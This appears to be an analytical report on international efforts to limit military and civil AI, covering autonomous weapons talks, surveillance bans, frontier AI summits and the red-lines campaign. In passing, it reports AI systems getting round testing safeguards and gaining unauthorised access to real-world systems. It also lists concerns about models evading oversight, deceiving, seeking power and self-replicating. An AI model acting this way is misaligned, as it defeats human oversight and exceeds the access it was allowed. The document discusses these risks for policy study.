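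The drop from 61 endorsing states to 35 is weaker evidence against the summits than it appears. Part of it reflects a change of government in Washington, and part may reflect the text's greater demands on armies. If vaguer texts attract more signatures, more endorsements would not have meant a stronger norm. The loss of the nuclear sentence is harder to excuse, because Britain and France, which wrote it with the United States, also endorsed the text that lacks it. Both would give up very little if the sentence were restored in Nairobi.

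## Autonomous weapons: the Paris Declaration and the Geneva talks

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons concern systems that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Governments have held these talks since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. After twelve years they have not settled whether they want a new protocol, which would be legally binding, or a political text. In February 2025 France and a group of mostly European states published their own political text.

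### The Paris Declaration

France presented the Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI enabled Weapon Systems on 11 February 2025, at the AI Action Summit it was hosting. Sofia Romansky, an analyst at the Dutch think tank HCSS, counted 26 signatories, "primarily European", in *Looking back at the AI Action Summit with Sofia Romansky*. France later gave the number as 28. Greece signed, but the United States, Russia and China do not appear to have done so. Sixty states, including China, signed the summit's general statement on AI, more than twice as many as signed the weapons declaration.

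The central promise of the Paris Declaration is that endorsing states will not authorise life-or-death decisions by an autonomous weapon system that operates completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, according to France's submission to the UN Secretary-General, *Contribution FR rapport SGNU A/RES/79/239*.

Unlike the American Political Declaration and the REAIM texts, the Paris Declaration contains a prohibition, but its qualifiers leave very little prohibited. It covers only weapons that operate completely ("totalement") outside human control, so even a small amount of control exempts a weapon. The "and" between human control and a chain of command is ambiguous, so the ban may cover weapons that lack either one, or only weapons that lack both. The second reading would exempt any munition that a soldier fires on orders, because it has a chain of command. A government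 breaks the promise only if it authorises such a weapon to make life-and-death decisions, so a malfunction would not count as a breach.

It is hard to name a real weapon that the declaration excludes. It does not exclude warships' automatic missile defences, because crews switch them on and supervise them. Israel's Harpy, a design from the 1990s, circles over an area, listens for radar transmitters and dives on one without anyone approving the target. Officers still have some control, because they choose the area and the type of signal beforehand. The best-known candidate for exclusion is a Turkish-made drone used in Libya's civil war in 2020. CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails* describes a 2021 UN report according to which the drone may have attacked soldiers without human control. Even then, the forces that launched it presumably decided where to send it and whom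 they were fighting.

The remaining category is a weapon that sets its own mission and chooses whom to attack, with no human direction. No army is known to want one. France had already rejected such weapons in 2019, when its defence minister, Florence Parly, said France would not entrust life-or-death decisions to a fully autonomous machine beyond all human control. Two years later, the defence ministry's ethics committee distinguished these machines from lethal weapons with some autonomous functions, which it was willing to accept under conditions. Other countries joined France in this policy through the Paris Declaration.

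### A loitering munition in a box

Suppose a commander has a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds something to attack. The commander sets it to search an area eight kilometres by eight for tanks for ninety minutes, then launches it. Software compares the camera's pictures with stored images of tanks. When it finds a match, the munition dives at the target without anyone checking the picture first.

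The Paris Declaration allows this because a person chose the place, the time and the type of target, so the munition is not completely outside human control, and because the commander answers to a general. It would still allow the attack if the box were eighty kilometres wide and had villages in it, if the hunt lasted all day, or if the targets were men with rifles instead of tanks. At some point most people would say that the commander no longer controls whom the munition kills, but the declaration provides no measure, such as an area or a length of time, for deciding when.

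France's explanation of human control is more demanding than the Paris Declaration's promise. France wants operators and commanders to be able to check a system's results against their own judgement and override them if necessary. Nobody can do that for a munition that has lost its radio link. But France also warns in the same submission against restricting a system so tightly that its benefits disappear, and accepts that the intensity of a conflict affects how much a command delegates to machines. An army under heavy attack could therefore widen the limits within which its weapons operate and still claim to be following French doctrine.

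### The Franco-German proposal and the guiding principles

France had already proposed a political declaration, jointly with Germany, when the CCW's group of governmental experts first met in November 2017. States would declare that humans should continue to make the ultimate decisions on lethal force and keep sufficient control over lethal weapons, and a code of conduct could follow. The proposal was a compromise between states that wanted a ban and states that wanted no new rules, and it satisfied neither group. In 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile asked for a mandate to negotiate a treaty, while the United States and Russia thought that any new instrument was premature.

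The group settled for guiding principles instead of a declaration. It agreed on ten in 2018 and added another in 2019, and the CCW's parties endorsed all eleven that November. Under these principles, international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and humans stay responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability can't be transferred to a machine. States should ensure accountability by operating these weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control", wording that France partly reused in Paris. How much people and machines should interact depends on the context. None of the principles forbids a weapon, which is probably why the United States, Russia and China could all accept them.

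In September 2019 foreign ministers from France, Germany and dozens of other countries endorsed a political declaration on autonomous weapons at the United Nations. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, called it "yet another step down the path leading to the inevitable treaty", according to Human Rights Watch (2019). In October 2022 the United States joined a diverse group of states, led by Austria, in a statement of concern about autonomy in weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate*. The signatories stressed that humans must exert "appropriate control, judgement and involvement". China, Russia and Iran did not support the statement, according to AFCEA, an American association for military communications and intelligence professionals.

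### Prohibit some weapons and restrict the rest

Since about 2023, support has grown in Geneva for what diplomats call the two-tier approach. Under it, states would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law, and would place limits and requirements on the others. Bruun and colleagues report that governments still disagree about which weapons belong in which tier.

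On its narrowest reading, the prohibition would change little, because using a weapon that cannot comply with the law is already illegal. It could still help if it also covered development and sale, or if states agreed in advance that certain designs can never comply. The restrictions would have more practical effect. For the munition in the box, they might set a maximum area and duration, require a working radio link, or rule out use where civilians live.

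Campaigners want the prohibited tier to be wider. Human Rights Watch proposes a treaty that would impose a general obligation to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force and would ban developing, producing and using certain systems. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the head of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Mirjana Spoljaric, asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. In their joint appeal, published by the ICRC, they called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross".

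They repeated the appeal in August 2026. Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) explains that an autonomous weapon may fail to notice that a combatant is surrendering or wounded, or that civilians have entered the area. On this view, a commander could use the weapon against tanks in a small area with no civilians, but never against riflemen. A tank is also fairly hard to mistake for anything civilian, while a man with a rifle may look much like a man with a shovel. The Paris Declaration does not distinguish between these two kinds of target.

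### How definitions move the boundary

Since 2024 the experts have worked from a "rolling text", a draft that the group's chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, updates after each round of talks. Its sections cover the description of the weapons, how humanitarian law applies to them, prohibitions and regulations, other measures for complying with the law, and accountability. Much of the argument in 2025 concerned the description, because the rules that follow apply only to weapons that fit it.

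One dispute is about the word "lethal". According to Bruun and colleagues, China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it, on the grounds that it appears in the group's mandate and title. Most states wanted to delete it, arguing that lethality depends on how people use a weapon and that the word could exempt weapons that injure people or destroy property. For example, the owner of a munition that searches for parked, empty trucks, or that carries a charge meant to wreck an engine and spare the driver, could say that it is not lethal and that no rule applies. The group explored a compromise, based on an ICRC suggestion, that would keep the word but add that a weapon is not excluded merely because it has no lethal effect or can be used without killing. Israel and the United States expressed initial support for this wording.

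The other dispute is over whether the description should cover only weapons that "identify", "select" and "engage" targets. India, Japan and Singapore want to require all three because they fear that without "identify" the rules would reach ordinary guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland, Britain and most others reply that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that the extra word could narrow the rules too far.

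The extra verb, "identify", matters more as armies divide the work among several systems. For example, a program at headquarters could analyse drone video and mark forty vehicles as enemy tanks, and a munition could then receive the list, pick one and strike it. A government could argue that the munition falls outside the three-verb definition because it only selects and engages targets that another system has identified. The program at headquarters falls outside it too, because it doesn't fire anything. The two-verb definition, which requires only selecting and engaging, covers the munition.

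There is no neutral definition of autonomous weapons. In SIPRI's 2025 yearbook, Bruun and colleagues described them as weapons that "select and engage" targets, and a year later their chapter added "identify". The ICRC and Human Rights Watch leave that word out. India and Singapore reasonably worry about guided missiles, but states could address this by listing exceptions, which would be easier to check than an extra verb.

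### "Context-appropriate human control and judgment"

The rolling text's central phrase on the human role is "context-appropriate human control and judgment". The chair introduced it to reconcile states that wanted "meaningful human control", which implies fairly constant human decision-making, with states that thought the necessary "human involvement" varies with the situation. Most governments endorsed the phrase in 2025. They liked that it includes both control (power over what the weapon does) and judgment (the thinking that goes into using it). India and Israel had reservations, partly because it was unclear whether the phrase applied to design, deployment and use alike.

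"Context-appropriate" control is a better standard than the Paris threshold. Almost any control is enough to keep a weapon from being "completely outside human control", whereas "context-appropriate" control must fit the circumstances. For a ninety-minute flight over an empty desert, limits on area and target type might be enough. Over a town full of refugees, a person should probably check the image before the munition strikes, and a commander who skipped that step would have to explain why. The standard has the same weakness as "appropriate" in the Political Declaration, because each army judges its own context.

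States also disagreed about the phrase's legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC argued that humanitarian law already implicitly requires human control and judgment. The United States regarded these as useful guidance for complying with the law, not as legal requirements. On the American view, critics could accuse a careless commander only of ignoring good advice. If Austria is right, they could accuse the commander of breaking the law, because even a non-binding text would describe a duty that states already have.

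### The General Assembly vote of December 2025

By September 2025, 42 of the CCW's parties were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Brazil spoke for the group, which included France, Germany and Pakistan, and left open whether the result should be legally binding. Other states said existing law was sufficient and the experts should keep clarifying how it applies.

Supporters of new rules had meanwhile taken the subject to the General Assembly in New York. In May 2025 the Assembly held two days of informal consultations, which 96 states attended. Many of them welcomed the chance to discuss issues that tend to get little attention in the Geneva talks, such as police use of autonomous weapons and the spread of these weapons to armed groups. Most still regarded the CCW as the right place for negotiations.

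On 1 December 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 80/57, its third on autonomous weapons, by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Bruun and colleagues list Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States as the opponents. Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained. A year earlier the United States had voted for the Assembly's resolution on the subject and Israel had abstained.

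The 164 votes for the resolution are limited evidence of support for a treaty, because it called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations" without specifying that the instrument should be a treaty. It encouraged further exchanges but scheduled no meeting, whereas the 2024 resolution had set up the New York consultations. Most governments were waiting for the CCW's review conference in November 2026.

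### What happened at the review conference

In September 2026, the experts preparing for the conference adopted a report that Magnus Løvold calls heavily watered down. Løvold works for Lex International, which supports a treaty, and his *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the most detailed account of the conference. Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on 16 November.

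Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. A larger group backed a protocol by 2028. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own midweek count, which, as Jurist points out, includes states that were only open to negotiating a binding instrument.

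The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons, and its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions to agree to any negotiations. Løvold describes the change in the mandate as follows.

| Time | Wording under discussion | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Agreement on both the task and the product |
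| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law | New rules, except "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts | The presumption that the result would be a protocol |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any mention of binding content |
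| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | "Negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" |

The conference ended just before five in the morning on 21 November. The experts have until the end of 2028 to write the instrument. The parties will decide afterwards whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

The loss of "negotiate" drew most of the commentary but may be the less important change, because states do write treaties under mandates to "elaborate" them. In 2019 the General Assembly, on Russia's initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the treaty five years later. However, that mandate specified a convention, while the CCW's new one specifies only "an instrument". Losing "prohibitions and restrictions" also weakens the mandate, because these words described the two-tier approach. The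 experts can still propose both tiers, but a state that opposes them can now reply that nobody agreed to include them.

The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the outcome "a significant step forward" in a statement (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC regretted the failure to agree on a clear negotiating mandate. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called the result an "empty agreement".

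The Swiss view has some merit. From 2024 to 2026 the experts' task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", and now they have to write the instrument itself. That is still a small gain for three years' work. Under an earlier mandate, the group had to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", and it achieved little. The consensus rule also applies to both the text and, later, its legal form, so Russia or the United States can stop the process at either stage.

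### Do declarations prepare treaties or replace them?

Many campaigners believe that political declarations help military powers avoid a ban by giving governments something respectable to sign when the public is worried about killer robots, which reduces the pressure to accept anything stricter. Declarations also take up diplomats' time, and their vague terms can become the starting point for later talks. Shannon Bugos of the Arms Control Association traced the American Political Declaration of 2023 to the CCW, where many states were calling for a binding ban. In a similar case, Human Rights Watch (2024) urged France to commit to a treaty and take a leading role in the process, and France presented the Paris Declaration thirteen months later.

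Defenders of declarations point out that a treaty does not bind states that stay out of it. In its submission on military AI, France calls it absolutely necessary that states that develop and use such systems participate, and concludes that decisions should aim for consensus. These states may accept only a political text, but it can establish common terms that lawyers later turn into binding rules. Lauren Kahn, then an analyst at Georgetown University, called the American declaration "incredibly significant" and a practical path to a binding agreement, according to The Organization for World Peace's *US leads groundbreaking global collaboration on military AI guidelines*. In CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, warns that UN talks on binding rules may become "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities".

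The Geneva record only partly supports the campaigners' suspicion that declarations draw states away from a treaty. France and Germany proposed the 2017 declaration and still joined the call for negotiations in 2025, although that call left the legal form open and France may still prefer a political text. The number of states that support binding rules has also grown as these declarations have multiplied. The suspicion is better founded for the United States, which presented voluntary norms as the alternative to a treaty in November 2026, but it had opposed a treaty long before it had a declaration to offer. Russia blocked the mandate without offering a declaration. The consensus rule and two determined opponents are enough to explain why there is no protocol.

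There is less support for the defenders' claim that military powers will accept a political text. The United States, Russia and China have all accepted the eleven guiding principles, which ban nothing and which each of them could have vetoed. Russia and China did not join the 2022 statement or the American declaration. In 2025, the United States and Russia voted against a non-binding General Assembly resolution, and China abstained. None of the three has endorsed the latest REAIM text. In practice, the texts defended as the only ones these powers will accept have been texts that the United States accepts under some presidents.

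It is harder to judge whether declarations can lead to law. Ideas from the guiding principles carried over into the rolling text, including the view that the right amount of human control depends on context. This is the kind of preparation defenders of declarations have in mind, but in the seven years since the principles it has produced better drafts and no legal obligation. If the experts finish in 2028 with a non-binding framework, the CCW will have taken eleven years to reach roughly what France and Germany proposed in 2017. A quick declaration in 2017 might have left more time to build on it, and the states that held out for a treaty bear some responsibility for the delay. They could fairly answer that a sentence about "sufficient control" would not have stopped any weapon then in development.

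Both sides pay too much attention to legal form and not enough to content. A protocol that banned only weapons "completely outside human control" would be legally binding, but the commander could still send the munition after riflemen in an area eighty kilometres wide. A political declaration that ruled out human targets and limited the size of the area would restrain the armies that joined it far more. The Paris Declaration may therefore do the most harm through its threshold, if governments treat that threshold in the next two years as the default place to draw the line.

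Løvold argues that states serious about limiting these weapons must now go elsewhere. They could negotiate in the General Assembly or outside the United Nations, as other coalitions did for the treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty and would probably stay out of a new one. Members could also leave, even if the treaty were legally binding. Five NATO countries on Russia's border, including Poland and Finland, announced in 2025 that they were leaving the landmine treaty because they felt threatened.

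A coalition of states could also write a stricter political declaration, as another coalition did on explosive weapons in 2022. The states behind the Paris Declaration would be obvious candidates. They could agree on a maximum area and duration for munitions like the commander's, and on a ban on human targets, without Russia's consent. They would have to accept limits on weapons that some of their own armies want to buy, which the Paris Declaration did not require.

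## Civil uses: surveillance, advanced AI and the call for red lines

Governments have met many times to discuss limits on civil uses of AI but have agreed on very few. The strictest, and one of the oldest, dates from November 2021, when the members of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, agreed that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. Presidents and company heads attended four later summits on advanced AI, but these produced no prohibitions. In September 2025 campaigners asked governments to agree on a set of prohibitions, or red lines, by the end of 2026.

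### UNESCO's sentence on social scoring and mass surveillance

The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO (2021) adopted at its general conference, consists mostly of practice standards, but a paragraph on proportionality also contains a prohibition and a reserved decision. The prohibition reads: "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." Social scoring means rating people's general trustworthiness from records of their behaviour, then treating them better or worse according to the rating. The reserved decision is in the preceding sentence, which requires "final human determination" for decisions that are irreversible or a matter of life and death.

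The prohibition has no exceptions, but it is only a recommendation, which states can apply on a "voluntary" basis, as IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) points out. The text also leaves "social scoring" and "mass surveillance" undefined. And because it prohibits using AI for these "purposes", a police force that runs facial recognition on every passenger in a metro can say that its purpose is to catch thieves. The South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* reports that Gabriela Ramos, UNESCO's lead spokeswoman on the text, called such technologies "invasive" but named no country that used them.

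UNESCO had 193 members at the time, including China and Russia. The United States and Israel had left at the end of 2018 and took no part. The United States rejoined in 2023, then announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

UNESCO's member states are legally required to report on the Recommendation, but not to follow it. UNESCO's constitution, which is a treaty, requires them to put each recommendation before their national authorities and report on what they have done about it. Each government writes its own report, usually every four years. UNESCO also offers a readiness assessment, a long questionnaire about a country's laws, institutions and skills, which dozens of governments have used. Neither procedure determines whether a state has broken the prohibition.

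### What the adopting states did

IPS noted at the time that UNESCO's members included countries known to use AI for this kind of surveillance. Russia has continued to do so. In 2023 Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and found that facial recognition cameras had helped police arrest hundreds of protesters. From 2022 the police also used cameras in the Moscow metro to detain people before they had protested.

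Nobody can bring a case under UNESCO's Recommendation, but a treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, gave one Russian protester a court to go to. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed activist, and police apparently traced him with facial recognition. In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. Russia had left the European human rights system by then and could ignore the ruling.

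China also adopted the Recommendation. Its social credit system consists mainly of blacklists and compliance records for companies and court debtors, and does not give each citizen a single AI-generated score, so it is a less obvious breach than its reputation suggests. China's surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang, which the UN human rights office criticised in August 2022, is much harder to reconcile with the text.

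Chile is a better example of UNESCO's influence, though the European Union's AI Act probably had more effect on its AI bill. Chile was among the first countries to complete UNESCO's readiness assessment, in 2023. In May 2024 its government updated the national AI policy and sent Congress the bill, which would forbid several uses of AI, including general social scoring. The bill sorts AI systems by level of risk in much the same way as the AI Act. The Act has banned social scoring since February 2025 and restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places. Neither rule can be credited to the Recommendation, because the European Commission proposed both seven months before UNESCO's members adopted it.

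### The 2023 surveillance principles

A smaller and mostly democratic group of states produced a more detailed text in March 2023, the Freedom Online Coalition's *Guiding Principles on Government Use of Surveillance Technologies* (2023). The coalition is a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet. Its 36 members drew up the principles, and eight other states joined them, including Albania, Ecuador and Iceland, according to ICNL's *Guiding Principles on Government Use of Surveillance Technologies*. The United States was a member at the time, although President Trump ordered its withdrawal in January 2026.

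The principles cover three misuses of technology: internet controls that suppress human rights, AI-assisted video surveillance that persistently identifies people "without an appropriate legal basis", and data analysis that helps a government target minorities, journalists or opponents. The legal-basis qualifier makes the second much weaker than UNESCO's sentence, because a government that wants to track everybody in a city centre can pass a law that allows it. Under the principles, such laws should respect human rights, but the legislature that passes them is the first to judge whether they do. Facial recognition is likewise acceptable under the principles when it is "lawful and appropriate in the circumstances".

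The principles are more useful on procedure than the Recommendation. Under the principles, governments should test surveillance systems in conditions close to real use, taking the human operators into account, check systems in service for discriminatory effects, and give people a remedy. The principles also encourage governments to keep logs. A journalist or a judge can ask whether a police force has done these things, whereas the meaning of "mass" surveillance may never be settled.

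Support for the idea grew for a while. In October 2023 the United States read a statement to the UN Human Rights Council on behalf of 58 countries (Freedom Online Coalition, 2023). The statement covered the same technologies and added commercial spyware.

Georgia, a member of the coalition, shows how little the principles restrain a government that has changed its mind. After large protests began in Tbilisi in late 2024, human rights groups reported that police were using facial recognition cameras to identify people who blocked the road outside parliament and fining them 5,000 lari each, more than twice the average monthly wage. Blocking a road was an offence, so the government had a legal basis. The warning against targeting opponents is more relevant to the case, but the principles provide no body to hear a complaint.

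In the United States, a company's contract has caused more dispute over surveillance than the principles have. According to the campaign Global Call for AI Red Lines, the AI company Anthropic refused in early 2026 to drop terms in its $200 million defence contract that ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. More than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to uphold the same limits.

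### Four summits on advanced AI

The summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 concern "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Their main texts are at most politically binding.

| Summit | Who joined | Who stayed out | Limits on the use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Russia, which had no invitation | None |
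| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders' declaration: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers' statement: 27 countries and the EU | China | None, but ministers planned to identify thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | United States, United Kingdom | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China | No major AI power | None |

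The Bletchley Declaration acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Its signatories agreed to identify the risks together and develop policies on them, while accepting that national approaches might differ. The agreement was modest, but the United States and China both endorsed its description of the danger.

The hosts of the Paris summit shifted its focus towards investment, access and the environment. The United States and Britain refused to sign the general statement, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation, while the British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. A smaller group signed the separate declaration on weapons at the same summit.

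### The thresholds promised at Seoul

The Seoul meeting came closest to setting an actual limit. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that 27 nations would work together on thresholds for severe risks. Examples of such risks were models that could help non-state actors obtain or use chemical or biological weapons (eNCA, *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit*) and models that could evade human oversight, for instance by getting round their safeguards. MLex (2024) reported that China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement.

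A threshold of this kind needs a test, a pass mark and a consequence. For biological weapons, evaluators might recruit two groups of people with no laboratory training, give both a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one, and let only one group use the model. Governments would have to agree on how much better that group must do before the risk counts as severe, and on what the developer must do then. The Seoul wording concerned risks that would be severe *without* appropriate safeguards, which suggests that a model could cross the threshold and still be sold if its safeguards were good enough.

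Ministers aimed to have proposals ready for the Paris summit nine months later, according to the law firm Freshfields. They do not appear to have agreed on a single threshold, then or since. In September 2026, groups including two organisers of the red lines campaign complained in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* that "the companies set, measure, and judge their own limits". They asked governments to use those limits to establish a common threshold that outsiders could verify, roughly the task ministers had set themselves in Seoul.

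The companies had made a firmer promise on the first day of the Seoul summit. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, undertook to publish thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Several companies then published frameworks. However, each chose its own tests and pass marks and could revise them, so a model that one company considered too dangerous might be acceptable to another.

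No official account explains why the governments' work came to nothing. The change of administration in Washington in January 2025 is an obvious explanation, because American companies build most frontier models. Technical difficulty probably contributed too, since a threshold is of little use without a reliable test. The European Union has a legal threshold, but it is based on computing power. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses "systemic risk". Developers of models above the threshold have duties such as testing and incident reporting, but the threshold does not define what level of danger is unacceptable.

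### Whether New Delhi traded content for signatures

The New Delhi declaration had the widest support of the four and was among the least demanding. It dealt mainly with access to computing power, skills, economic growth and trustworthy AI, and its initiatives were voluntary. The United States could therefore endorse it without contradicting Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who said during the summit that the country totally rejected global governance of AI.

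The Bletchley and Paris declarations had not restricted any use of AI either, so India did not gain these signatures by removing limits. The United States had refused to sign the Paris statement even though it forbade nothing. Many of the governments in New Delhi also wanted cheaper computing power more than they wanted rules for models built in California, so for them the declaration's content was an improvement.

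The task of defining severe risks was gone. China's record fits the suspicion that including this task deters countries from signing, since China joined the summit texts of 2023, 2025 and 2026 but not the Seoul text, which mentioned thresholds. That is only one case, and China may have stayed out because Britain and South Korea had organised the Seoul summit largely around American allies. Still, no summit has yet produced a plan for thresholds that both leading AI powers signed.

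### What the Global Call asked for

The Global Call for AI Red Lines began on 22 September 2025, during the annual meeting of the UN General Assembly. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* counted more than 200 signatories at the launch, including ten Nobel laureates and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The campaign now claims more than 300 signatories, along with over 90 organisations. It is run by the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, which are both research and advocacy groups.

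The campaign defines red lines as specific prohibitions on uses or behaviours of AI that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. It urged governments to agree on such lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Its proposed next steps are less ambitious, with a political commitment coming before any law. By the deadline, either the General Assembly could pass a resolution welcoming the lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states could issue a ministerial statement opening talks on a treaty.

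The campaign offers ten examples but endorses none of them. Six concern people's use of AI for purposes such as nuclear launch decisions, mass surveillance, or manipulating large populations through superhuman persuasion. The other four concern what a system can do, including helping to develop weapons of mass destruction and copying or significantly improving itself without human authorisation.

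Several of the examples come from earlier statements by experts. The Universal Guidelines for AI, which hundreds of experts supported in 2018, would require an institution to shut down a system that people could no longer control and would forbid governments from giving their citizens a general-purpose score. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. Its first red line concerned systems that replicate or improve themselves, and others covered deception, the pursuit of power, cyberattacks and help with weapons. The scientists described the list as incomplete and expected to add to it.

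The campaign overstates what governments have already accepted. It describes a ban on delegating nuclear launch authority "or critical command-and-control decisions" as a principle agreed by the United States and China, but Biden and Xi affirmed human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It also counts Vance among the political leaders who have voiced support for binding international guardrails, which is strange given the Trump administration's record.

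### Too vague, or too early

Critics usually complain that the Call asks governments to oppose things that everyone already opposes. Gizmodo's *AI experts urgently call on governments to think about maybe doing something* described the plan as a search for extreme cases that all sides could agree were bad. The sceptics' argument about shallow agreements applies here too, because a government can support a ban on "unacceptable" risks without giving up any system it uses or intends to use.

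Some of the examples do have this weakness, including the line on self-improvement. A company could let AI systems design and test most of a new model while a manager approves each stage. The manager's approval is explicit human authorisation, so the company would stay within the line even if no human understood the changes. The word "significantly" leaves further room for interpretation. The campaign's organisers seem to have noticed the difficulty, because their statement of September 2026 asks governments to limit self-improvement, with or without human approval, until developers can do it safely.

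Others object that the red lines are premature because nobody can measure superhuman persuasion reliably, and a rule written for this year's systems may not suit the next generation. The campaign replies that scientists and diplomats should work out the definitions together, and that specialists in some fields have already started. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons published a report in March 2026 that begins a list of ways AI could aid chemical weapons. The campaign's main argument is that waiting will leave less technical and political room to act while the harm becomes more likely.

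That last argument has grown stronger. In September 2026, twenty governments appealed for control of frontier AI, saying that capable systems had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. A rule against such behaviour is hard to call premature once it has occurred. The campaign is less convincing on vagueness. A petition can reasonably leave definitions to later talks, but the campaign also asked for operational red lines with enforcement within fifteen months, and it had no agreed draft for governments to sign.

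The campaign's historical examples are also inconclusive. It praises the non-binding UN Declaration on Human Cloning of 2005 for establishing "a crucial global norm". The General Assembly adopted it by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, after governments had failed to agree on a treaty. Its wording appeared to condemn cloning for medical research as well as for reproduction. Britain, which allowed such research, voted against the declaration and continued to allow it. The Biological Weapons Convention, another of the campaign's precedents, is a binding treaty with a broad prohibition, but the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after joining it. These cases suggest that governments can agree on a prohibition early, but they give less reason to expect that states will observe it.

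### The Geneva Dialogue

The campaign had hoped the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance would consult scientists, companies and civil society on red lines and summarise them in its outcome document. The General Assembly created the Dialogue in 2025 as a forum open to every member state. It first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to the CADE Project's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

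According to IISD, Secretary-General António Guterres told the meeting that red lines were one of four priorities, alongside safety, capacity and transparency. The co-chairs' summary gives more prominence to other themes, including unequal access to AI, infrastructure, human rights and the protection of children. The summary commits nobody, because it records what people said and governments did not have to negotiate it or vote on it.

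Red lines were discussed more fully at an event around the Dialogue, organised by civil society groups and the UN human rights office. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* reports that participants said states should prohibit or suspend AI systems that are fundamentally incompatible with human rights. They also wanted communities affected by AI to help draw the lines. The scientists in Beijing, by contrast, worried mostly about systems escaping control. The campaign says that the same six dangers, from biological weapons to children's safety, came up at all its workshops. Mass surveillance was not among them, although it was the subject of the one prohibition that UNESCO's members had already adopted.

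### What governments had offered by December 2026

The campaign reports contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries, and representatives of Brazil, Britain, India, Japan and others attended its workshops. None of these governments appears to have endorsed the Call. Pressure on them increased in September 2026, when the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked the Human Rights Council for agreed red lines. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) says Türk also wanted independent verification.

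The closest thing to a response came on 21 September, when the leaders of Norway and Finland, with eighteen other countries and the European Commission, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were among the first to sign, and within days AI Safety Connect put the coalition at more than 27 heads of state and government.

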